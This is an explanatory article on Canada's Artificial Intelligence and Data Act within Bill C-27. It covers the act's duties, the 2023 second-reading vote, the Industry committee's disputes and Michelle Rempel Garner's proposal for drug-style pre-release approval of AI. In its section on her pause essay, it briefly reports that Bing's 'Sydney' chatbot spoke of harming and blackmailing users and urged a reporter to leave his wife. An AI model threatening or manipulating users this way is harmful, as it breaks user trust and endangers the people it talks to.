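# Canadian MPs and senators on AI regulation and AI risk

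## What was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and what power did MPs and senators have over it?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the Canadian government's first attempt at a general law on artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, then the Liberal Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced it in the House of Commons on June 16, 2022, as Part 3 of a larger bill, C-27. The other two main parts would have replaced Canada's private-sector privacy law from 2000 and set up a tribunal to hear privacy appeals. Parliament never passed the bill, which was still with a House committee when the session ended in January 2025.

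Canada's Parliament has two chambers, an elected House of Commons and an appointed Senate. The House had 338 seats for members of Parliament (MPs) at the time. Justin Trudeau's Liberals governed with fewer than half of those seats, so they needed votes from another party to pass bills. The Conservatives were the official opposition. Most of the remaining seats belonged to the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, and the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP). The Greens had two seats.

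The privacy parts of C-27 reworked a 2020 bill that died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election. The AI part was new, and no public consultation came before it. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, later told MPs that industry, academics and civil society had not expected it. "It just appeared on the scene," she said, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*.

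### What the act would have required

AIDA would have applied only to the private sector, and only to trade that crosses provincial or national borders, according to *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the Library of Parliament's guide to the bill (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022). It would have exempted federal government institutions, along with any product or service controlled by the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the country's signals intelligence agency.

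Most of the duties applied only to a "high-impact system". A company that built and sold software for ranking job applicants, for example, would first have had to work out whether its product was high-impact. If it was, the company would have had to put measures in place to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or "biased output", and monitor whether those measures worked. It would have had to keep records of the measures and of its reasons for classing the system as it did. It would also have had to post a plain-language account on a public website of what the software was for, what decisions or recommendations it made, and how the company was limiting the risks. If use of the software caused material harm, or was likely to, the company would have had to tell the minister as soon as feasible.

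Charland and colleagues summarize harm under AIDA as physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property, or financial loss. Biased output meant treating someone worse, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. These are consumer-protection and human-rights ideas. A large-scale disaster would have counted under AIDA only as the sum of its injuries and losses to individuals, and the definition had no separate category for harms such as damage to elections or national security.

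The minister would have enforced the act. Charland and colleagues explain that the minister could demand a company's records, order an audit at the company's expense, and require the company to act on the findings. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it or offering it. The minister could also designate a senior official as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate to that official any ministerial power except the power to make regulations. Despite the similar title, this commissioner would have been less independent than the Privacy Commissioner, who is an officer of Parliament and does not work for a minister.

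A company that broke the duties faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, or up to $5 million or 2% if prosecutors used the quicker summary process. Separate criminal offences covered building AI with personal information known to be illegally obtained, knowingly or recklessly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, and releasing a system to defraud the public. For these offences, the maximum fine rose to $25 million or 5% of revenue, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day. A company could defend itself against the lesser charges by showing that it had taken due care.

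### The blank cheque

All of this depended on the term "high-impact system", which the bill left to regulations to define. Elizabeth May, a Green MP, read aloud in the House that a high-impact system was one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". No such regulations existed. "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked, in a speech available on openparliament.ca. The threshold for "material harm" and the scheme of administrative penalties were also to be set later by regulation.

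In Canada, cabinet or a single minister writes regulations under powers granted by an act, and the House does not normally vote on them. A member voting for AIDA was therefore voting for a set of duties without knowing which systems they would cover. The complaint got its best-known name, a "blank cheque", from an essay by legal scholars Maroussia Lévesque and Florian Martin-Bariteau, excerpted on the Berkman Klein Center's page *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*. They argued that the minister would write the rules and then act as "judge, jury and executioner", and that businesses as much as citizens needed a regulator independent of the government of the day. Scassa, in *Regulating AI in Canada*, also saw a problem in the same minister being responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Geist (2023), a law professor who writes on Canadian technology policy, thought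 the government should start over.

The phrase about the playbook is a little overstated. Cabinet as a whole would have made most of the regulations, including the test for high impact, and the minister alone would have settled smaller matters, such as the form of the records. This doesn't weaken the objection much, since cabinet's regulations would also have bypassed a vote in the House.

Champagne answered that the law had to be able to "grow and evolve over time". Opening the second-reading debate on November 4, 2022, he told the House of Commons that the act would immediately set clear limits on the most harmful conduct and leave the rest to be worked out with industry and civil society. His department made a longer case in a companion document, archived as AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. Gowling WLG's *Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data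 Act* dates it to March 13, 2023, nine months after the bill. Officials argued that regulations could target the right systems more precisely than a statute, stay aligned with the European Union's AI law, and change as the technology did. They listed factors they would weigh, including the severity of possible harms, the scale of use, and whether people could realistically opt out. They also named the kinds of system they had in mind: tools that screen people for jobs or credit, biometric identification, recommendation feeds that shape behaviour at scale, and systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving cars.

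This argument gained some support when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the bill appeared. Scassa later told MPs that the bill "was not prepared for generative AI". A list of systems fixed in the statute in June 2022 would probably have left out chatbots, and Parliament would have had to amend the act to add them. But the first regulations would also have taken at least two years from the day the bill became law, according to the department's timetable: six months of consultation, a year of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft and three more to take effect.

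The government's case for making the minister the enforcer was weaker. The companion document's stated reason was "to ensure that policy and enforcement move together as the technology evolves". That is a reason for rule-makers and enforcers to coordinate, but it doesn't explain why both should answer to the minister who promotes the industry. *AIDA companion document overview and questions* (Sookman, 2023), by a technology lawyer, called the companion document an "information and marketing document" that left the main criticisms unanswered. Later that year, Sookman told a House committee that so much ministerial power was "an affront to Parliament" (Tech Newsday, *Proposed Canadian AI law 'fundamentally flawed,' Parliament told*, 2023).

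### Who could change the bill

A bill goes through much the same steps in each chamber. At first reading, a member introduces it without debate. At second reading, members debate and vote on its principle. A committee then hears witnesses and reviews the text clause by clause, and its members propose and vote on amendments. The full House can amend the bill again at report stage and takes its final vote at third reading. The bill then goes to the other chamber, which repeats the process. Both chambers must agree on the same text before the bill can receive Royal Assent. Even then, AIDA would not have come into force until a day chosen by cabinet. Prorogation, the formal end of a session, kills any government bill that has not received Royal Assent.

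An ordinary MP can speak and vote at these stages, question ministers, present petitions and, with a seat on the right committee, move amendments. An MP can also introduce a bill. On November 28, 2022, one of the days on which the House debated C-27, the Conservative Arnold Viersen introduced a bill proposing a national strategy on human trafficking (House of Commons, 2022). Time to debate such bills is limited, though. A lottery decides whose bills come up for debate, and most never become law.

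Opposition parties have more leverage, at least in a minority Parliament, where their members together outnumber the government's on committees. If they agree, they can rewrite or defeat a clause, choose witnesses, and order the government to hand over papers. In September 2023 the Industry committee, which was examining C-27, adopted a motion to obtain the draft amendments Champagne had said he was considering. He acknowledged the motion in a letter (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023). Opposition parties cannot set the pace in the House, because the government decides on which days members debate its bills. It gave C-27 five days of second-reading debate over five and a half months.

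The chair of a committee, usually a government MP, runs its meetings and votes only to break a tie. The chair's influence comes from ruling on whether amendments are in order. An amendment ruled out of order never comes to a vote unless the members overturn the ruling. In an exchange on openparliament.ca about a different bill, C-69, the Liberal chair Peter Fonseca ruled on a Bloc amendment about open banking just after its mover had asked for a recorded vote.

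Parliamentary secretaries are MPs whom the prime minister picks to assist ministers. They sit outside cabinet and have no say over a bill beyond their own vote, but they present the government's case in the House and in committee when the minister is absent. When a bill spends months in committee, opposition members can end up bargaining with the parliamentary secretary rather than the minister.

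Senators can amend a bill, delay it or vote it down. They can also introduce bills that do not spend public money or impose taxes, but an MP must take these through the House, as the New Democrat Richard Cannings was doing in November 2022 for a Senate bill on the use of wood in public works. Senators never voted on AIDA because it did not reach the Senate. Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the official record of C-27, marks every Senate stage as "Not reached". That left senators with speeches, committee studies and alliances with MPs. The Senate's social affairs committee studied AI, and the Parliament of Canada published its report in 2026.

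### The vote of April 24, 2023

Privacy took up most of the second-reading debate. Champagne told members several times that sending the bill to committee would be the best Christmas present they could give the country's children, and the Conservatives replied that the bill failed to recognise privacy as a fundamental right. On AI, the different parties made rather similar complaints. Ryan Williams, the lead Conservative speaker, said Part 3 needed a complete rewrite and a bill of its own. He said it provided for no independent expert regulator and did not mention facial recognition, which the House Ethics committee had just studied. His colleague Pat Kelly objected to leaving so much to "vague future regulation". René Villemure of the Bloc called the AI act "more of a draft than a law" and said it relied on the industry's good faith. He supported the bill in principle, but wanted the government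 to split it so that the privacy half, which he thought was ready, could go ahead without the rest.

The government never split the bill. On November 22, 2022, however, the NDP's House leader, Peter Julian, asked the Speaker to apply Standing Order 69.1, which lets the Chair divide the vote on a bill that joins unrelated measures. The Conservatives agreed with him. A parliamentary secretary disagreed, arguing that privacy connected the parts and that members could not judge the risks of AI to personal information if they considered them separately. The Speaker ruled for the NDP on November 28. According to the text on openparliament.ca (2022), the ruling was based on how little connected the parts, since Part 3 referred to the rest of the bill only once, to borrow a definition of "personal information". There would be two votes, but still one bill and one committee study.

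MPs voted on AIDA separately from the privacy parts of Bill C-27, so they could have defeated it and let the privacy law carry on. The House of Commons' *Journals No. 183* (2023) show that on April 24, 2023, Parts 1 and 2, the privacy parts, passed by 205 votes to 109, and Part 3, the AI act, passed by 203 to 112. On the privacy parts, openparliament.ca's *2nd reading of Bill C-27* shows the Liberals, the Bloc, the NDP and the Greens in favour and the Conservatives against. The Journals print names without parties, but the lists for the two votes are almost the same, so the parties split the same way on AIDA. The totals differ slightly because a few members voted in only one division and one MP, the Toronto independent Kevin Vuong, voted for the privacy parts and against AIDA. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Calgary Conservative who had spoken in the debate, voted no both times.

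The 203 votes for AIDA included those of 24 New Democrats and 28 Bloc members. Together, the two parties could have defeated the act by 164 to 151, but neither could have done so alone. Both had serious doubts about the text but voted for it, which makes sense at a stage where members vote on a bill's principle and leave the wording to a committee. Because both votes carried, C-27 went to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology as a single bill.

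## What did the Industry committee's members do to the bill?

The Industry committee kept Bill C-27 for twenty months and never sent it back to the House. Its members pushed the government into publishing a much fuller version of the bill's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) and questioned witnesses about it. They then got stuck on the privacy half of the bill and never voted on AIDA.

### The members

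Twelve MPs sat on the committee. The chair, Quebec City Liberal Joël Lightbound, voted only to break ties, which left five Liberals, four Conservatives, one Bloc Québécois member and one New Democrat voting regularly. The opposition members could win any vote 6–5 if they all voted together, but they lost if one of them voted with the Liberals.

Ryan Turnbull, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, spoke for the government and wanted the bill passed soon. In a hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca, he told witnesses that AIDA had already gone through more than 300 consultations. But the meetings took place after Champagne introduced the bill, and an MP who had gone through the minister's list told the Industry committee that 216 were basically with big business and 28 with academics.

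Rick Perkins, a Nova Scotia Conservative and his party's industry critic, wanted exact wording. He argued that general descriptions were no use to anyone when companies would face large fines and individuals could go to prison under AIDA. He sometimes overstated the danger. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 089* (2023), he said an academic could be jailed because a company later commercialized the academic's system, but AIDA limited prison terms to knowing, reckless or fraudulent conduct.

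His colleague Brad Vis, from British Columbia, cared most about children. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #102 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he called C-27 a "broken bill" and doubted that the industry department could run an AI regulator. He also asked what would happen if the act shut out training data produced by children in poor countries. Ryan Williams, who had led for the Conservatives at second reading, asked witnesses to grade AIDA from one to ten.

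Brian Masse, a New Democrat from Windsor, Ontario, wanted the privacy law dealt with first and the AI act put in a separate bill. He later told the House that he had asked Champagne for this in 2022 (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, 2024). He also asked about workers. He was wary of voluntary promises, and when Champagne announced a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023, Masse wanted to know which companies had not joined, because some had never joined a similar agreement on the right to repair.

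The Bloc's Sébastien Lemire wanted a federal law that would leave Quebec's privacy law in place and fit with Europe's rules. He asked Champagne whether AIDA had a review clause that would let Parliament align it with foreign laws in, for example, 2026. Champagne replied that it had none because a framework built on principles could adapt without one. Lemire also pressed officials on whether creators would be paid when AI drew on their work, and they pointed him to a separate consultation on copyright. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show that Jean-Denis Garon held the Bloc's seat by January 31, 2024. He arrived after the dispute over the missing text, in time for the amendments.

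### Nine weeks without a text

That fight began at the first hearing, on September 26, 2023. Champagne told the members he had listened to them, and he announced eight changes to the bill, three on privacy and five on AI. The AI changes would define the classes of high-impact system, add duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, separate the duties of developers from those of operators, strengthen the AI and Data Commissioner, and bring the act closer to the European Union's. Perkins asked him to table the amendments. When a Liberal member also began asking about them, Masse interrupted to ask whether they existed as legal text or only as ideas.

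The amendments were still only ideas. Champagne said the legal text would come at clause-by-clause study, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 086* (2023). Every witness would have testified by then. Masse said he would get many calls from people asking what they were supposed to comment on, and joked that he could have ChatGPT draft the amendments from the minister's speech.

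Two days later Vis moved that the committee order the minister to hand over the amendments, along with the briefing notes and memos about them, within five business days. The votes in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023) show how much depended on Lemire's vote. Turnbull tried to end the debate and lost 6–5. Perkins tried to halt the study until the text arrived and lost 6–5 because Lemire sided with the Liberals. Turnbull then proposed dropping the briefing notes and replacing the deadline with "when they are available". Perkins got the deadline restored, again by 6–5, with Lemire's support. The order then passed 6–5.

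According to openparliament.ca, Turnbull defended Champagne by saying that the minister had never claimed to have amendments in hand and had only shown that he was open to them. This was partly right. Champagne had said "These are the amendments that we are proposing to the bill", which goes further than openness. But he had also told the members that same afternoon that he was asking officials how quickly they could draft the wording, so he probably did not have a finished text.

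On October 3, the committee received a letter describing the amendments. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications new law will* that the high-impact rules would cover tools used in health care, policing, justice, employment, content moderation and search. On October 17, Perkins compared the letter with the minister's September speech. In the speech, the minister had promised to strengthen the commissioner's role. In the letter, the government said it "would support amendments" on the subject, which suggested that someone else would write them.

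Perkins's new six-part motion would have summoned the deputy minister, demanded speaking notes and stopped work on the bill until everything arrived. Lemire thought the request for the text was legitimate but wouldn't stop the hearings for it. Masse wanted only the text. "I don't need another Abbott and Costello skit," he said of bringing the minister back. His first attempt at a compromise ended in a tie, which Lightbound broke by voting no. His second reduced the motion to one demand, for the three privacy amendments by October 20, and passed 11–0. Department officials who had come to answer questions about the bill waited through more than an hour of the debate.

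The privacy drafts arrived on the day they were due. In his covering letter, Champagne (2023) hoped the committee could now continue "without further delay". The members had agreed to wait for the AI amendments until the AI hearings, and the amendments came on November 28, nine weeks after the announcement. The argument had taken up most of two meetings, but it allowed witnesses on AIDA to comment on something close to the act the government wanted. They could not have done so under Champagne's original plan.

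### What the November text changed

The new text, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, Champagne's department, replaced the bill's open definition of a high-impact system with a list in the act itself. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

- decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order of priority
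- the use of biometric data to identify people, unless they consent to it as a way of proving who they are, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating or ranking content on search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices covered by existing law
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- help for police officers in their law enforcement work

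A company selling software to rank job applicants would no longer have to wait for regulations to learn whether the act covered it. Cabinet could still add, change or delete classes of systems, but it would first have to consider how severe the possible harms were, who would suffer them, and whether another law already dealt with them. Most of the duties still ended with some version of "in accordance with the regulations". The change therefore met perhaps half of the "blank cheque" complaint, because MPs would know which systems they were voting to regulate but would not know in any detail what companies would have to do.

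The classes were so broad that an AI tool that typed up a police officer's notes could fall into the last one alongside facial recognition. The department replied that a low-risk use would need very little mitigation, but the draft required an impact assessment, tests, records and an operating manual for every system in a class.

The duties for general-purpose systems were new. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use, take measures against the risks, test whether those measures worked, and have a qualified outsider check its compliance. It would also have had to make its "best efforts" to let people detect AI-generated text, images, audio and video with free software. Whoever ran the system would have had to monitor it. If its use caused serious harm, or the safeguards did not work, they would have had to report to the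 commissioner and shut the system down until they fixed the problem. Systems already on the market, such as ChatGPT, would have had until a date set by regulation to comply.

Two limits matter for the later debate about AI risk. First, the duties began only when a company put a system on the market or into commercial use, so they would not have applied to a dangerous model still in a laboratory. Second, a company had to assess adverse impacts in general but had to mitigate only risks of "harm or biased output". The amendments did not change AIDA's definition of harm, which focused on losses to individuals.

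The commissioner gained the power to investigate, enter business premises and test AI systems. The minister could ask for an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds for one. These changes partly met the objection that one minister would both promote the industry and police it. However, the commissioner would still have worked inside the department, and the minister would still have issued the orders to fix or shut down a system. The minister would also have held the commissioner's powers whenever the post was vacant.

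### The hearings on AIDA

Members and witnesses now had to deal with a largely new act. Vis complained at meeting 102 that this was the second time a massive package from the minister had changed the bill in front of him. He also misread the seven classes as areas where the minister didn't think AI should be used, when they were uses the act would have allowed under conditions. His complaint that none of the seven dealt with children was sounder. Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals agreed that any new classes should include something on protecting youth.

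At the same meeting, the committee discussed whether to separate AIDA from the privacy law. Bianca Wylie, who works on digital governance, told the members to strike the AI act from the bill. She argued that AI in a day care and AI for planning bus routes had so little in common that no general set of categories could work. Ana Brandusescu, a McGill University researcher, wanted several departments to redraft the act together, with public participation. Alexandre Shee, an AI executive, wanted Parliament to pass it with further amendments. Masse later told the House that witness after witness had answered his question about splitting the bill with a resounding yes. Many did favour a split, but some of them wanted the AI act redone and others wanted it passed sooner.

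Masse and Vis came closest to each other on labour. Shee said that about 80% of the work in AI was collecting, labelling and preparing data by hand, and that the act did not require disclosure of these workers' conditions. He cited a magazine report about a 15-year-old in Pakistan who did such tasks for as little as one cent each. Vis took this up in his question about children's data. Masse asked Brandusescu which office should protect workers. She replied that it would take several, including the labour departments, because the industry department was not fit to do it alone.

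Catastrophic risk came up from the start, when Champagne opened the hearings and cited a warning letter signed by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In October, Perkins noted that some large companies called AI a threat to humanity's existence while other people in the field saw just another version of supercomputing, and he took the disagreement as a reason to be careful with the wording. On January 29, 2024, two witnesses presented the two sides to the committee, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Todd Bailey, a lawyer at the industry group Scale AI, said that AI was "still just math" and that fear made for bad laws. He wanted AIDA split off and studied properly, and pointed out that AI businesses made up only 5% of the witnesses.

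Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics professor at the University of Toronto, wanted the act passed as soon as possible but thought it missed the largest dangers. Its definition of high-impact, even as amended, was about harm to individuals. She asked the members to extend it to systems likely to cause systemic harm in any field, such as financial instability, election interference or threats to national security, and to create a mandatory registry. She was right about the text, because an AI trading system that destabilized a market would not have fitted easily into any of the seven classes. Two days later, at meeting 107, Viviane Lapointe, a member of the governing Liberals, raised the same gap in the government's bill. She used financial markets as her example in a question to the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot, recorded on openparliament.ca.

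Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent representatives to meeting 109, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #109 for Industry, Science and Technology*. They had a lot at stake in the November text, since the class on moderating and ranking content covered Google's and Meta's main products. By then witnesses had asked for the definition of high-impact to be widened, narrowed, clarified or removed, but the members never got to choose among these options.

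### Stuck in the privacy half

The committee began clause-by-clause study on April 8, 2024. Masse counted more than 200 amendments, when a bill of this kind would usually attract a dozen at most. AIDA was in clause 39, after the new privacy law and its tribunal, so members had to finish both before they could vote on any of the AI text.

The members also had other business, and openparliament.ca's *Industry, Science and Technology Committee in 2024* lists studies of wireless prices, a troubled federal green-technology fund and foreign workers at a Windsor battery plant. Just before the first votes on C-27, Vis asked for extra meetings on Canada's poor productivity. At one sitting on amendments, the committee had before it both Garon's change to an NDP amendment and a motion demanding the notes for the deputy minister's breakfast speech about AI. The bill was still in committee at meeting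 134, eighteen meetings after clause-by-clause study began.

The main obstacle was the tribunal. Officials defended it as a check on a Privacy Commissioner who would have much stronger powers. Masse objected that it would let political appointees overrule an independent watchdog. He pointed to the Competition Tribunal, which had made the Competition Bureau pay millions in legal costs to the telecom company Rogers. The dispute had nothing to do with AI, but it held up the AI act because the government had put the act and the tribunal in the same bill.

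The Liberals blamed the opposition for delaying the bill. When the Conservatives forced a meeting about cellphone prices in January 2024, Turnbull warned that "the more we delay on Bill C-27, the more we fall behind", and his colleague Tony Van Bynen said the harm from AI might be impossible to undo. Perkins replied that members could do two things at once (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2024). He had proposed extra hours for an earlier study for the same reason. The Liberals' charge was weak in this case, because the House was on its winter break and Perkins withdrew the motion on the day the AIDA hearings resumed. His attempts in the autumn to suspend the study until the minister produced his amendments are better evidence of delay.

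The Conservatives replied that the bill was slow because it was badly written. Bernard Généreux, another of their members, said the party had no intention of filibustering and only wanted witnesses to see the proper text. Perkins added that the government had itself held the bill for a year before second reading. The debate actually opened less than five months after the bill was introduced, and the vote came after ten. But the complaint about drafting is hard to dismiss, because the government had announced major changes to its own bill before the first outside witness spoke.

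Masse blamed both parties. On December 10, 2024, he told the House that the Liberals had ended up filibustering their own bill in committee "because they did not know what to do", and that Champagne had promised further amendments that never came. Masse was arguing for a motion that day, and the NDP had its own objections to the tribunal, but his account is consistent with the distribution of votes on the committee. Opposition members had enough votes to rewrite the tribunal clauses if they agreed on how, and government members could stop them only by prolonging debate.

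His motion would have let the committee divide C-27 into two bills, one with the privacy law and the tribunal and the other with AIDA. The Liberals opposed it and defended a single approach to privacy and AI, according to openparliament.ca's summary of the debate. The bill had not been divided by January 6, 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and Parliament was prorogued. AIDA died without a vote on any of its amendments. The legal recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, which the Conservatives had asked for and Champagne had agreed to on the first day of hearings, died too.

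## What does Michelle Rempel Garner argue about AI?

Michelle Rempel Garner, the Conservative MP for Calgary Nose Hill and a former cabinet minister, thought Bill C-27 should never have reached the Industry committee, mostly because of its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). But in early 2023 she suggested that governments hold new chatbots back from the general public until someone had shown they were safe, which went further than anything in the bill.

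### Governments built for humans

Rempel Garner's argument begins with a Substack article, *Government + AI = does not compute* (Rempel Garner, 2023). In it, she argued that governments assume humans are the most intelligent and most valuable beings on the planet. Because governments judge everything else by how useful it is to people, she wrote, they have no way of dealing with something that might judge people the same way. She later told the House that the article was from January 2022, but it describes ChatGPT as a month old, so it must be from January 2023.

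Rempel Garner used fire as an example. The law lets people heat a house with fire but forbids them to burn down someone else's. This works because the law can apply to the person who starts the fire. If fire became sentient and decided for itself what to burn, there would be no such person. She expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she described as AI that could show sentience, to present governments with the same problem in the short to medium term.

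Rempel Garner's argument doesn't really depend on AI being sentient, because it is hard to say who is responsible when a program chooses its own means of reaching a goal. By April 2023 she was instead defining AGI by ability, as AI that matches or surpasses humans at carrying out tasks, learning and understanding, but she kept the image of a sentient fire.

In January, Rempel Garner asked the government and Parliament to study AGI that year. She thought governments could pay for broad research that private investors would not, and could set limits on how people developed and used the technology. But she doubted that the existing bureaucracy could do this, and compared its attempts at digital regulation to playing an MP4 on a VCR.

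### A pause on release

A month later, Rempel Garner made a more definite proposal in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, which she wrote with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known inside the company as Sydney, talked about harming and blackmailing users, and it told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Marcus and Rempel Garner took this as a sign that companies were releasing products they had not properly checked.

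They rejected letting the companies regulate themselves because of what had happened with social media. They also rejected a ban on AI research, which the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had proposed, because it could deprive humanity of advances in science and medicine. They proposed letting research continue under ethical rules but pausing large-scale deployment until there was a working safety framework. An example of large-scale deployment would be a company quickly releasing an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of people.

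Marcus and Rempel Garner modelled their plan on drug approval. A company tests a new drug on a few people, then on more, and can sell it only when a regulator accepts the evidence. They pointed to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as an example of what can happen when oversight is weak. Under their plan, a company would have to show that its AI system was safe before releasing it, and the government would not have to wait for proof of harm.

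The comparison with drug trials is limited because a trial tests one drug for a particular condition, while people use a chatbot for almost anything and its maker can change it the following week. The essay left open what evidence would be enough and how a country like Canada could hold back a product launched in the United States. A pause on deployment also wouldn't protect against a system that is dangerous while still in the laboratory.

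### The speech against AIDA

On April 20, 2023, four days before MPs voted on the bill in principle, Rempel Garner told the House that AIDA "needs to be shelved". She said that reading it after ChatGPT came out was like reading a bill to regulate scribes and calligraphers after the invention of the printing press. The speech is in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #181*, and she published it on Substack the same day.

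She objected that AIDA took rule-making away from legislators and gave it to a few regulators behind closed doors. This repeated the "blank cheque" complaint, but she added that AI now affected so much of society that the rules had to be debated openly in Parliament. She also said that the bill was mostly about penalties, that it did not set out a plan for Canada in an AI economy, and that the final regulations were years away. She was right about the delay, since the department's own timetable allowed at least two years. Her economic point is weaker, because Ottawa had industrial plans outside the bill. According to The Logic (2025), it had committed billions of dollars over the previous decade to attracting AI researchers and encouraging data centres.

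Her objections are also hard to satisfy together, because Parliament is usually slower than cabinet. C-27 had already taken ten months to reach its first vote. Rempel Garner proposed that Parliament agree on principles and direct the government to follow them. That would have kept the biggest choices public, but officials would still have had to write the detailed rules.

Rempel Garner (2023) listed seven principles in the Substack version, *AI is changing at warp speed. Government is crawling along behind*. She wanted Canada to take a global approach, support research while checking safety, get alignment right, teach people to use AI, deal with privacy and data ownership, regulate nimbly, and prepare for technology that surpasses humans.

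She said governments had a role in alignment because companies were racing to release products, not to fix the problem, but she didn't say what that role should be. In the speech, she defined alignment as "immutable" guardrails that keep an AI working toward its intended goals, while the essay with Marcus had defined it as safeguards that keep an AI from harming humans. These definitions differ because an AI can harm people while doing what its maker intended, as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people does. Testing before release might catch both kinds of failure, but research on alignment as she defined it in the speech would only help with systems that stray from their purpose.

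On safety, she repeated the case for drug-style trials and a pause on deployment. On global rules, she took up a proposal by Marcus and the AI researcher Anka Reuel for an international agency like the one for civil aviation. She told René Villemure of the Bloc Québécois that data crosses borders so easily that a patchwork of national rules would make the problem worse. For her last principle, she repeated the argument from January, with the fire example. She asked how a government would operate once humans were no longer the most capable beings, and complained that AIDA ignored the question. She had no answer yet and said her list was incomplete.

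### Can drug-style approval be fast?

Rempel Garner wanted regulation to be quick and flexible, and warned that rigid definitions would soon be out of date. This is more compatible with drug-style approval than it may seem, even though drug approval is slow and protects people partly through that delay. A rule that companies must show their products are safe before release would make them wait, but it can stay the same as the technology changes. Parliament wouldn't have to keep rewriting the law, and nobody would have to list the dangerous systems in advance.

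Approving AI models the way drugs are approved has two problems. Rempel Garner worried that bad interventions would "halt positive growth", and a long approval queue could do that, especially if every update to a model needed a new review. The more serious problem is that someone has to judge the evidence. For drugs, that is a permanent regulator with expert staff and a lot of discretion, working mostly out of public view, which is close to what she disliked about AIDA. She wanted experts in charge instead of "a patchwork of bureaucrats", but experts with the power to block a product would be regulators too.

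The government's November 2023 amendments moved partway toward her proposal by adding checks on general-purpose systems before release. But companies would not have needed permission to release these systems, and permission to release is the main thing a drug regulator controls.

### The caucus with Senator Deacon

In the same speech, Rempel Garner invited members to join a working group she was starting with Senator Colin Deacon, an independent who later backed a ban on superintelligence. She hoped members of all parties could learn about AI together before their parties took fixed positions. The two launched the group on May 19, 2023. Hemmadi (2023), in *Rempel Garner, Deacon form multi-partisan ‘emerging tech caucus’*, reported that the group hoped to meet every week or two to hear from companies, academics and civil society groups. At least eight senators had joined, and MPs from all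 parties had taken part, but the founders would not name them. The group could not summon witnesses or amend bills.

The Cross-Partisan Working Group on Emerging Technology and Regulation became the Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology. Liberal MP Anthony Housefather and Brian Masse, the New Democrat MP on the Industry committee, joined as additional co-chairs. Deacon credited Rempel Garner with the idea in a statement reproduced in the Senate of Canada's *Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology*. "We regulate in decades, and these technologies are changing each month," he told senators.

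The caucus issued a report on a summer of discussions with people in Canada and abroad. According to Goldberg, in *Emerging technology policy*, the report's first lesson was that Canada needed more forums. That is a thin result for a group worried about slow government, but the caucus had set out to educate members, and it is hard for outsiders to measure how well it did that.

Rempel Garner also worked on AI at the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organization of national parliaments. She and another legislator, Neema Lugangira, led the drafting of a resolution on AI, democracy and human rights. The union's assembly adopted it in October 2024, three months before AIDA died. According to the Parliament of Canada, one of the resolution's 25 action points was for parliaments to adopt or strengthen legal frameworks for AI.

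### Questions about deepfakes

At the Industry committee's meeting 107 in January 2024, Rempel Garner began by asking whether AIDA would protect women from sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Andrew Clement, a retired University of Toronto professor, said it would not. His colleague Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist, said the bill was not clear enough about monitoring what AI systems produce.

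She then asked about copyright and whether trade agreements could force Canada to adopt American or European AI rules because it had not worked out its own. Finally, she asked for a yes or no on effective accelerationism, a movement that favours developing AI as fast as possible. She described it as leaving humanity to "our benevolent AI overlords". Clement said "Absolutely no", and Papernot called for wider consultation.

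In her questions, she invited the witnesses to condemn the bill, and on the whole they did. But openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology* shows that their opening statements were more mixed. Papernot thought the November amendments were moving in the right direction. Clement wanted AIDA sent back for redrafting, but he also recommended eight changes if the members went ahead, including an independent commissioner and a ban on the most dangerous systems.

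Deepfakes were also a slightly unfair test of AIDA, which would have regulated businesses that dealt in AI systems. Posting a fake nude of a classmate is a matter for the Criminal Code, and Rempel Garner's own bill treated it that way. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-412* (2024), which she introduced that September, would have made it a crime to publish a fake intimate image of someone without their consent, with up to five years in prison in most cases and more in the worst.

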